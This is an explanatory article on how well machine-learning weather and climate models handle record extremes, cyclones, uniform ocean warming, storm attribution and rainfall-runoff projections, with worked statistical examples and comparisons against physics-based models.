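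Over all days, the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at nearly every forecast length, and the gap was widest in the shortest forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and forecast temperatures that were too low for the hot records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the new value exceeded the old record. Results for 2018 were similar, and the pattern held across seasons and climate zones.

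Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in the training data. They think learned models interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations have no such limit. They expected learned ensembles to share the weakness because they are trained on the same ERA5 data.

### How far a perfect forecast falls short

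An error that grows with the size of the record does not by itself reveal a cap. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each issue a single forecast, and their training pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that a day's temperature, relative to normal for the date, is

temperature = signal + noise.

Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by the sum of a signal, which a forecaster can know some days ahead, and noise, which the forecaster cannot. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The best forecast of the average outcome is then the signal itself. Because signal and noise vary equally, each contributes half of an observed extreme on average. On days that turn out 8 °C above normal, the best forecast will have averaged 4 °C above normal, and on days that turn out 10 °C above normal, it will have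 averaged 5 °C. The average shortfall grows by half a degree for each extra degree of observed warmth, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

More generally, the average shortfall is

observed extreme × noise variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

In forecasts two days ahead, the noise is much smaller than in the example. If it makes up a tenth of the total variance, the shortfall is a tenth of the extreme. The formula therefore predicts the straight-line growth that Zhang and colleagues found, but does not show how much of that growth comes from noise. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that, for any distribution, a perfect forecast of the average falls short, on average, of outcomes selected for exceeding a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

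A perfect forecast of the average also predicts too few records. In the example, the real temperature is more than 8.5 °C above normal on about one day in 740, but the forecast is that high on only about one day in 90,000.

HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might unfold, not an average over the possibilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing it with a forecast of the average is not like-for-like. Being a single simulation explains why HRES predicts about the right number of records, but does not fully explain why it is closer to them. A perfect simulation would be the signal plus its own random noise, unrelated to the noise in the real weather. On days selected for an observed extreme, it would also fall short by half, and its errors would be more scattered.

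HRES must therefore have some other advantage on records. Wessel and colleagues found that it was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas an ordinary member would be above the average about half the time. HRES's finer grid may be one reason, and another, discussed below, is the data that researchers use as the truth.

### Counting false alarms as well as misses

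Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicts a record every day never misses one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. They avoid it by evaluating forecasts on all days with proper scores, which are best, on average, for a forecaster who states the true probabilities.

The Brier score is the simplest. For each day it is

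(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance of a record is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% gets an average score of 0.09. Saying 0% gives 0.10 and saying 50% gives 0.25. If only the days with a record counted, the best answer would be 100%.

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature exceeded the record. For that, Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than *z*, *x* is the observed temperature and *r* the old record, the score is

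∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*x* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*, taken over all *z* above *r*,

where 1(*x* ≤ *z*) is 1 if the observation is no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the day reaches 43 °C, the score is about 1.4 °C, mostly because the forecast was too cool. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the score is still 0.6 °C, because the forecast gave an 84% chance to a record that did not fall.

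To address the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms separately and compared HRES with GraphCast on the cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not a record occurred. HRES did better in both checks.

### Learned ensembles and the heat of 2022

Only ensembles can be scored on their probabilities in this way, and several learned ensembles existed by 2026. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google: WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, which they call WeatherGen. They compared both with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. Because weather services rarely issue raw output, they also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

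| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

On 19 July 2022, the United Kingdom had its first 40 °C day. Every member of the raw ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London, even 12 hours ahead, but the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

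The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, which suggests that much of the raw ensemble's failure came from a cool bias and too little spread near the ground. These are statistical faults in the forecast rather than a failure of the physical equations beyond the record. But the correction went too far, and the corrected ensemble forecast about 40% more records than occurred. This excess showed up in the Brier score but would not have appeared in a count of misses.

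Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the advantage holds for records that fall by a wide margin. They tested four learned ensembles on land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, on a coarser 1.5° grid. The records came from 1979–2021, and they measured how far each new value exceeded the record in standard deviations of that month's highest local value from year to year. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on ECMWF's threshold-weighted score for heat by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2–10% at the record and 26–46% at two standard deviations beyond it.

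For wind, the learned models' advantage over ECMWF shrank as events went further beyond the record. Three of the four models beat ECMWF at the old record at every forecast length. But ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse than ECMWF, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead. The fourth model, a small version of GenCast, was worse than ECMWF throughout.

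The growing advantage for heat does not show that a learned model can forecast the most extreme heat when it occurs. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the test had only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. Nearly all of the gain came from days when no such record fell. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble forecast these records 8.3 times as often as they occurred, and the many false alarms worsened its score. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, but in the 28 cases where such a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution was 18% worse than ECMWF's.

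Both studies support the view that learned ensembles give better probabilities of ordinary heat records than ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022, but neither supports a general cap on learned forecasts.

### Two versions of the truth

Such a comparison needs a reference for the observed weather, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. The two often disagree about records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

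The choice can reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the single forecasts for 2020 and scored those made two days ahead on the records in ERA5. The table gives each model's root-mean-square error on those records.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
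| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES and the learned models each win when the data closest to them count as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring each model against the data closest to it, which meant HRES's own analysis for HRES and ERA5 for the learned models. The table's 0.87 °C and about 1.4 °C come from this comparison. It also gave HRES an easier target, because the team had picked cases that were extreme in ERA5, and the operational analysis was slightly less extreme on them. HRES was also ahead when they checked the models against the operational analysis alone, but that check favours HRES because the analysis is its own. HRES's lead for wind is harder to dismiss, since it holds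 in all four combinations that Van Velthoven and colleagues tried.

The data used in the October studies can instead favor the learned models. Wessel and colleagues scored their main results against the operational analysis, which the developers of both learned ensembles had used to fine-tune them. Results against ERA5 were mixed, with ECMWF's ensemble giving better probabilities for heat records at midnight UTC. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growing advantage for heat may also come from using ERA5 for both the old records and the training data.

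Weather stations provide a more neutral test, although both datasets draw on their readings. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, each with its own record. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The learned ensembles still did better than ECMWF's, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. These misses occur partly because a single thermometer can be hotter than the average of a grid cell.

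### Cyclone winds

Storms are a harder test for the models than heat. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of up to 15 days for 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they measured how much probability an ensemble had given to the place where the storm actually went. In 2025, FGN, the model underlying WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to score, and an operational GenCast did better on 78%.

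In the 2025 storms, both learned models underestimated the strongest winds in the operational analysis, while the average bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. Some of this underestimate probably comes from the training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the models' storms were closer to ERA5's in strength, even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. The models did capture the relationship between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the analysis.

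Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that had become hurricanes, so their test does not measure how often the models forecast hurricanes that never formed. They also did not repeat the experiment that withheld cyclones from training. All their models had trained on strong storms, so a good forecast of a new one may reflect transfer from those storms. FourCastNet's failure is still the clearest evidence on storms stronger than any in the training data from any region, and nobody has published the same experiment with one of the new ensembles.

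*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 journal papers that compared learned and physics-based models on extremes. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models still did better on the intensity of the strongest events and on records. The review excluded the October studies because it covered only journal papers, and almost all the tests on records used single forecasts of the average. Messori and colleagues recommend starting all models from the same conditions, judging them against independent observations, and reporting ordinary extremes and records separately. Some of the largest gains in the review came from combining the two approaches, for example by using machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast.

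### Days ahead and decades ahead

A forecast for next week starts from the observed atmosphere, which often contains the beginnings of the extreme. A planner needs the chance of the extreme in any given year, which is roughly the sum, over all possible starting states of the atmosphere, of

(how often the state occurs) × (chance that the extreme follows from it).

The October studies test only a model's estimate of the chance that an extreme follows the states that occurred in 2022. They do not test how often the model would produce those states if it ran freely for decades. An estimate for 2076 also requires that frequency to be right for a warmer climate.

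Skill at forecasting an extreme event does not guarantee skill at estimating its probability. According to the review by Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave locally, but worse over the whole region. Curves fitted to earlier temperatures had given the heatwave a probability at or near zero. Lancelin and colleagues' emulator likewise gave useful forecasts but wrong return periods.

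A forecaster may tolerate modest errors in frequency, but they carry over directly to estimated return periods. Two days ahead, the four learned ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecast between 0.64 and 2.52 times as many of the deepest heat records as occurred. A model that made errors of that size in a long simulation would put the return period of a true 100-year event between 40 and 156 years. These ratios come from only 28 cases, so the real errors could be smaller or larger.

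Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic about long simulations of tropical cyclones. If an emulator cannot learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones, simulating thousands of years adds no reliable information about storms stronger than any on record, and the length of the training data still limits estimates of such storms. They suggest adding stronger storms from physics-based models to the training data. Storms like those Hakim and Agrawal constructed could be used, but modelers would have to decide how often to include them.

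The October tests also revealed little about how the models handle a warmer climate, because 2022 was only slightly warmer than the training years. At the recent pace of warming, the temperature gap between 2022 and the middle of 1979–2017 is about as small as the gap in the AI Model Intercomparison Project's test on later years. The year 2022 was also the third in a row of La Niña, the cool phase of the Pacific cycle, which tends to lower the global average temperature. WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to the end of 2021, so its test year had almost the same climate as its last training year.

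## Do learned atmosphere models respond correctly to warming?

Forecasts of 2022 are little evidence of how a model would behave above a much warmer ocean. Climate modellers' standard test is to run an atmosphere model twice, once over observed sea surface temperatures and once with those temperatures raised by 2 K or 4 K everywhere, and subtract the first climate from the second. Carbon dioxide is the same in both runs, so the difference is the atmosphere's response to the warmer sea alone. The atmosphere adjusts quickly, so ten simulated years can be enough.

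### What a warmer sea should do

No observations exist to check the result against, because the real ocean has warmed unevenly and by less than 2 K, while greenhouse gases and aerosols also changed. Henn and colleagues therefore use physics-based models as a source of plausible answers, not as the truth. Those models agree on several responses, and theory explains most of them.

Land should warm more than the sea. In the tropics, winds keep the air several kilometres up at much the same temperature over land and ocean. Over the ocean, warmer rising air condenses more vapour, which releases more heat, so the air aloft warms more than the surface. Suppose the air aloft warms by 3 K when the sea warms by 2 K. Over completely dry land, nothing condenses and rising air cools by 9.8 K per kilometre whatever its temperature, so the ground must also warm by 3 K. Real land contains some moisture,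 so its extra warming is smaller.

Global rainfall should increase by about 3% per degree. That is less than half the 7% increase in the vapour that air can hold, because condensation heats the atmosphere and the atmosphere can lose that heat only as fast as it radiates. The regional pattern follows roughly from

change in (rain − evaporation) ≈ 0.07 × warming × (rain − evaporation).

With 2 K of warming, a place where rain exceeds evaporation by 3 mm a day gains another 0.42 mm a day, and a place where evaporation exceeds rain by 2 mm a day loses another 0.28 mm a day. A warmer planet should also lose more energy to space. If it lost less, any warming would cause more warming without limit.

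### Eight models under one protocol

The organisers of the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) requested this experiment for all eight of its models, which came from six groups. Each group ran five simulations from October 1978 to the end of 2024 using observed ocean conditions, then repeated them with the ocean 2 K warmer and again with it 4 K warmer. Henn and colleagues compared the results with those of GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model from the US agency NOAA, for which only the 4 K warming run was available.

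The models differed far more in their temperature responses than in their simulations of the past. Each model had the same kind of response at 2 K and at 4 K. The groups used different values over land, where there is no sea temperature, so the table also lists the values each model received there. It also shows how well each model simulated the warmth of the test years.

| Model | Sea temperature input over land | Response to an ocean 2 K or 4 K warmer | Warmth of 2015–2024 |
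|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | The model's own land values | Land warms more than sea, close to GFDL-CM4 | Close to ERA5 |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the ocean and raised with it | Land warms more than sea, close to GFDL-CM4 | Close to ERA5 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Long-term average, not raised | General warming, no extra warming over land | Close to ERA5 |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | The model's own land values | Sea air warms too little, land cools | Too cool |
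| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 K, not raised | Sea air warms too little, land cools | Too cool |
| MD-1.5 | Long-term average, not raised | Sea air warms too little, land cools | Too cool |

The eighth model, NeuralGCM, simulates the same atmosphere as NeuralGCM-HRD but outputs it at a different resolution. ArchesWeatherGen is a generative version of ArchesWeather, and MD-1.5 is a University of Maryland model that advances one month at a time. It is physically implausible for land to cool when the ocean warms. The rainfall responses also varied, though most of the models that predict rain showed more of it in the tropical rain belts, as GFDL-CM4 did.

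Land inputs do not consistently explain the failures. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD both use their own land values, but one cools the land and the other warms it. ArchesWeather warms the land even though its average land input is unchanged. DLESyM's success is less impressive than it looks, because its land inputs rose by 2 K or 4 K along with the ocean.

The three models that cooled the land are also the three that were too cool in 2015–2024. Baxter and colleagues found that these models' average land temperatures for that decade were 0.85 to 1.1 K too low. Errors in the later-years test were therefore some indication of failure in a much warmer climate. Errors in the training years were less useful for this, since cBottle-1.3 reproduced the warming in those years well. However, the two ArchesWeather models did well in the test decade and still lacked the extra land warming. With so few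 independent models, the match between the two tests could be partly luck.

In *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”* (August 2026), an anonymous referee for *Geoscientific Model Development* asked for major revisions. The referee complained that compliance with the training rules was uneven. DLESyM was trained on data up to June 2016, which included eighteen months of its test decade and the strong El Niño of 2015–16. ACE2.1-ERA5 was trained only on data up to 2008, and the next six years were used to choose between versions. The referee also objected that the physics-based benchmark was a single run of a single model, ending in 2014, and that a low error against ERA5 shows only closeness to the data the learned models were fitted to. The warming runs did not impose the same change on every model, and the referee asked for documentation of the change applied to each.

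In October, a second referee judged the paper ready to publish and described sea temperature as a "back-door" through which human influence reaches models that receive no carbon dioxide. By mid-November, Henn and colleagues had replied publicly only to the journal editor's demands about archiving code and data, not to either referee. Their paper does disclose DLESyM's extra training data and the different inputs over land. The single benchmark matters little for the land result, because physics-based models generally agree that land warms more than the sea, but it matters more for regional rainfall, on which they disagree.

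### Rain, upper air and radiation

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, examined more than surface temperature. They ran ACE2-ERA5, NeuralGCM and an earlier version of cBottle for ten years with the sea surface 2 K warmer, and compared them with AM4, another NOAA physics-based model.

| Response to a 2 K warmer ocean | ACE2-ERA5 | cBottle | NeuralGCM | AM4 (physics-based) |
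|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra warming over land | No, parts of the land cool | Too weak | Yes | Yes |
| Extra warming high in the tropics | Much too weak | Much too weak | Yes | Yes |
| Heaviest tropical daily rain, per degree | +3.1% | +4.5% | +3.8% | +4.6% |
| Net energy lost to space | Rises too little | Falls | Not an output | Rises |

The learned models did best on rainfall. All three increased global rainfall by about the expected 3% per degree of warming. ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM also made wet regions wetter and dry regions drier, and pushed the subtropical dry zones towards the poles as physics-based models do. cBottle does not output evaporation, so Zhang and Merlis could not check its regional water balance.

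The models could perhaps learn this response from today's weather, because warm air already holds more vapour than cool air, and tropical rain increases steeply once a column of air contains more than about 50 mm of water. That threshold should rise in a warmer climate, since warmer air needs more vapour to saturate. It rose by about 10 mm in AM4 and NeuralGCM and by less in the other two models. The smaller rise by itself would produce too much rain. But in the moistest columns, rain increased less in the learned models than in AM4, so the two errors partly cancel in the global average.

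That cancellation doesn't help a drainage engineer, who cares about the wettest days. On the heaviest 0.1% of days (third row of the table), 2 K of warming would increase rainfall by about 6% in ACE2-ERA5 and about 9% in AM4.

cBottle's energy balance was its worst failure. As the sea warmed, the model absorbed so much more sunlight that the planet gained energy overall. A real ocean under such an atmosphere would keep warming. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the ocean, however, cBottle responded stably. They infer that patches resemble what the record contains, such as El Niños, whereas warming everywhere at once does not.

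NeuralGCM came closest to AM4, probably because its equations of motion tie winds to temperature. It strengthened the high-level westerly winds as AM4 did, while the wind changes in ACE2-ERA5 and cBottle were not clearly related to the normal pattern. But NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere far too much. It also became unstable over the 2 K warmer version of the ocean used for ACE2-ERA5, so Zhang and Merlis gave it average sea temperatures from a more recent period. On some types of processor, the public version drifted until it failed.

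### What the models learned well

With historical ocean conditions, Henn and colleagues found that most of the learned models had smaller errors than a physics-based one in the average climate at the surface and in the upper air. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison. In the training years, seven AIMIP models had average errors in near-surface temperature between −0.47 and +0.16 K, while five physics-based models ranged from −0.86 to +2.82 K. The learned models had an advantage because they were trained on ERA5 and the errors were measured against it. Still, they simulate the present-day climate realistically.

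The learned models also respond well to El Niño. Henn and colleagues measured the monthly sea temperature anomaly in a region of the central Pacific and calculated how much the local weather everywhere on Earth changed per degree of that anomaly. Over the tropical oceans, the learned models' errors were small compared with the response itself, and most did slightly better than GFDL-CM4. Errors were larger in the test decade, by a similar margin for nearly every model, probably because the decade is so short. The first referee rightly wanted a narrower description of this skill, because the models are given El Niño's sea temperatures and simulate only the atmosphere's response.

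Learned models have also reproduced some long-term regional changes. Rucker and colleagues found that ACE2 and NeuralGCM reproduced the Arctic's fast warming as well as or better than physics-based models. ACE2 best reproduced warming through the depth of the atmosphere in the northern middle latitudes, although, unlike NeuralGCM, it has no equations of motion. Results were less consistent for heat extremes. Both learned models captured the rise in western Europe's hottest day of the year but underestimated it in the US Southwest. In the Midwest, NeuralGCM captured the trend, ACE2 missed it, and the physics-based models overestimated it.

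Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, tested ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM with the standard diagnostics for physics-based climate models and call the results encouraging. They used sea temperatures from a dataset other than ERA5, which adds a mild test of generalisation. Of the two NeuralGCM versions built to handle rainfall, one completed three stable runs to the end of 2014 and the other completed none.

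### The right trend from the wrong input

Baxter and colleagues examined whether the AIMIP models reproduce the warming of 1981–2014, nearly all of which is in their training data. In ERA5, land outside Antarctica warmed by 0.96 K. Physics-based models given the observed sea temperatures produced 0.63 to 1.06 K of warming (5th to 95th percentile over all runs). The same range for the learned models was more than three times as wide, from −0.28 to 1.18 K. The lowest values came from MD-1.5, in which land cooled slightly. Without it, the range was 0.26 to 1.24 K.

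Some of the realistic trends arose by accident. In the two ArchesWeather models, global land temperature jumped between 1981 and 1994, at a different time in each run. The jump started in the stratosphere. A straight line fitted through such a jump looks like steady warming. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jump, the ratio of land to ocean warming dropped by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

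The problem was harder to detect in ACE2-ERA5, which reproduced the warming smoothly. Unlike the AIMIP models, it takes carbon dioxide as an input. Baxter and colleagues compared 37 runs with rising carbon dioxide and 37 with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years. The model lost the warming only in the fixed runs.

The nearest physics-based equivalent is a set of runs that used observed ocean conditions but held greenhouse gases, aerosols and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels. Land warmed by 0.60 K in those runs, two-thirds of the 0.90 K it warmed when the influences changed as observed. These runs fixed all the outside influences, while the other experiment fixed a single gas, but that difference can hardly explain the gap between two-thirds of the warming and none of it.

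ACE2-ERA5 apparently relied on carbon dioxide to predict land warming and learned little about how the sea warms the land. When Zhang and Merlis warmed the sea but kept carbon dioxide the same, the model did not warm the land properly. ACE2.1-ERA5, which its developers trained without carbon dioxide, reproduced very little of the historical land warming. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason.

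A projection built on such a model can be right or badly wrong, depending on the scenario. Suppose the physics-based result is 0.6 K of land warming from the sea and 0.3 K from other influences, but the emulator assigns all 0.9 K to carbon dioxide. Suppose also that the effects add up and grow in proportion to their causes. The table shows land warming for futures in which the sea and the other influences change by one or two times as much as in the record.

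| Sea warming, relative to the record | Other influences, relative to the record | Physics-based split | All from carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 1 × | 0.9 K | 0.9 K |
| 2 × | 2 × | 1.8 K | 1.8 K |
| 2 × | 1 × | 1.5 K | 0.9 K |
| 1 × | 2 × | 1.2 K | 1.8 K |

The results in the first two rows would pass any test based on a future that resembles the past. The third row resembles a future in which emissions have slowed but the ocean is still warming, and there the emulator would underestimate the heat that buildings face. The last row resembles a rapid rise in emissions, before the ocean has caught up. The error is larger still if a user takes sea temperatures for 2076 from a climate simulation but leaves carbon dioxide at today's value, because the emulator would then show hardly any extra warming over land.

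ACE2-ERA5 got the cause of at least one trend right, the summer strengthening of a pattern of alternating northerly and southerly winds over the North Atlantic and Europe. With carbon dioxide fixed, it still produced 68% of the trend in one measure of the pattern's strength, almost the same as the 69% in physics-based models without changing forcing. But both kinds of model made the pattern too weak. An index of the pattern was 3.70 m/s in ERA5, compared with −0.91 to 2.22 m/s in the learned models and −0.96 to 1.81 m/s in the physics-based ones. Winds like these affect where heat and rain go, so a model with the right global warming can still give the wrong change for a region.

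### Narrow ensembles

Planners often read the spread of an ensemble as the range of climates to prepare for. Landsberg and colleagues split that spread into internal variability, the variance between runs of the same model, and model uncertainty, the variance between the averages of different models. They did this for five of the AIMIP models and for five physics-based models run with historical sea conditions. They left out cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, the two AIMIP models that generate weather purely by removing noise from random fields, because those models' runs varied too little.

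The square roots of these variances, for monthly land temperature, give a sense of scale:

| Source of spread | Physics-based models | Learned models | Learned models, ocean 2 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | 1.7 K | 1.5 K | 1.6 K |
| Model uncertainty | 1.5 K | 0.9 K | 1.2 K |

The learned models agree with one another more closely, which is unsurprising because they all trained on the same seasons from the same dataset. The variance between them roughly doubled over the warmer ocean, though this estimate is imprecise. Neither their agreement nor the increase in variance measures how wrong the models are.

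The narrower spread also makes extremes milder. The hottest 1% of months over land were more than 1 K hotter in the physics-based ensemble. Landsberg and colleagues attribute 86% of that difference to each model's regular variation, mostly the seasonal cycle, and a small part to chance weather.

The physics-based range is not necessarily correct. Compared with ERA5, the physics-based ensemble varied too much from month to month and the learned ensemble varied too little, but the learned ensemble was closer. It may be the better choice for studying today's climate if researchers correct for its mild extremes. Its good match with ERA5 is little help for studying a warmer climate, because some of its models simulate cooler land when the ocean warms.

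### The Oroville Dam storm

A planner may want to know how much worse a particular past storm would be in a warmer world. In February 2017 an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of moist air, brought heavy rain to northern California and contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, simulated the storm in three climates with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet.

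The researchers started each model from the observed weather of 5 February and ran it for six days. They repeated the runs for the late nineteenth century and for 2080–2099 under very high emissions, shifting the starting temperatures by the average difference between each period and the present in 20 physics-based models. They compared the results with those of MPAS-A, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid over California, run in the same three climates.

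In MPAS-A, warming since pre-industrial times had added about 1 kg of water vapour above each square metre around the dam, or 5–6%. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet gave similar increases, but SFNO gave almost none. In the late-century climate, MPAS-A added 4 kg at the storm's first peak and 6 kg at its second, and every learned model added less. So the learned models other than SFNO could handle a shift to a climate somewhat cooler than their training data, but all of them underestimated the extra moisture in a much warmer climate, which is the case that matters for dam safety.

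SFNO lost nearly all the added warmth within a day, partly because the starting state was inconsistent. Warmer air takes up more room, so the heights of the pressure levels should rise with temperature, but the team had at first changed only the temperatures. A physics-based model corrects such a mismatch as it starts. SFNO apparently relied on the old heights and returned to the old temperatures. When the team adjusted the heights too, SFNO's response came much closer to MPAS-A's, and FourCastNet's also strengthened. The same adjustment made GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's responses worse, which would be surprising if they had learned the physical link between height and temperature.

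Baño-Medina and colleagues also ran 540 forecasts based on FourCastNet and compared them with 21 from MPAS-A. At the first peak, the increase in vapour since pre-industrial times was statistically significant in the large ensemble (*p* = 0.006) but not in the small one (*p* = 0.16). They present this as an advantage of large ensembles, but most of the difference in significance comes from the larger increase estimated by the FourCastNet ensemble. It estimated 1.08 kg per square metre, compared with 0.56 for MPAS-A, while the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 0.40 and 0.36 kg.

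In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) repeated the three-climates experiment of Rackow and colleagues with a newer mix of models. GraphCast again drifted towards the cooler climate it was trained on, most strongly over the northern hemisphere in summer. GenCast grew too warm over the southern oceans, and by the tenth day of its forecasts for the simulated 2049 it had lost almost all its skill near the poles. AIFS and NeuralGCM were the most stable. The errors differ in sign as well as size, so a correction that improves one model's forecasts of a warmer climate could make another's worse.

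## Local models of floods, rainfall and heat

Even with a perfect projection of the global atmosphere, engineers would need other models to estimate how high a particular river will rise or how hot a particular valley will get. Some of these models turn weather into river flow, some turn coarse weather into local weather, and some generate storms that are missing from a short record. Developers usually fit them to a few decades of data, so they can fail in a warmer climate even when the climate projection they start from is right.

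### How a network turns weather into river flow

A river responds to months of past weather, because snow and soil hold water back. Many hydrologists therefore use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers forward from day to day as its memory. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, built one for the Great Lakes region with 256 memory numbers. To predict one day's flow, it reads a year of daily weather. Each memory number *c* changes every day according to

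*c*(*t*) = *f* × *c*(*t* − 1) + *i* × *g*.

Here *g*, between −1 and 1, is new information calculated from the day's weather and the network's previous state. The factor *f*, between 0 and 1, sets how much old memory to keep, and *i*, also between 0 and 1, sets how much new information to add. The network then calculates

*h*(*t*) = *o* × tanh(*c*(*t*)),

where *o* is another factor between 0 and 1, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the 256 values of *h* plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative.

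These equations have no term for snow, but a memory number can come to behave like a snowpack if it grows on cold, wet days and shrinks during a thaw. Wi and Steinschneider cite earlier research that found memory numbers that closely tracked soil moisture and snow in networks trained only on river flow.

Hydrologists get the best results by training one network on many basins and giving it fixed facts about each, such as slope, soil and forest cover. The Great Lakes network was trained on 141 basins and predicted the flow in 71 others. Its median Kling–Gupta efficiency in those 71 basins was 0.72 for the years after the training period, where 1 is a perfect match. Three process-based river models, which use explicit equations to calculate how water moves through soil and snow, scored 0.54 to 0.55 with settings taken from nearby basins.

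### Temperature as a stand-in for evaporation

Much of the water that falls on a basin evaporates from soil and plants before it reaches the river. Sunlight supplies most of the energy for this. In the record, hot days are mostly sunny days, so a neural network trained on it can predict evaporation quite well from temperature. Greenhouse warming weakens that link because it raises the temperature without adding much sunlight. On a future day that is 4 °C warmer with the same sunlight, the basin should lose only a little more water, but a network that uses temperature as a proxy for sunlight will predict a much larger increase.

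The same error occurs in some of the formulas that hydrologists use to estimate potential evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants would lose if the soil never dried out. The Hamon formula uses temperature and day length. The Priestley–Taylor formula uses the net energy from radiation, with a smaller adjustment for temperature. With the coefficients that Wi and Steinschneider chose, the two formulas give almost the same average in today's climate. But if a 20 °C day warms to 24 °C and the radiation stays the same, the Hamon estimate rises by about 26% and the Priestley–Taylor estimate by about 6%.

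That gap matters because the river gets only the water that does not evaporate. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a basin in a year, 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. A 6% rise in evaporation would reduce the flow by 9%, and a 26% rise would reduce it by 39%. Actual reductions in flow are smaller because dry soil often cannot supply the extra water.

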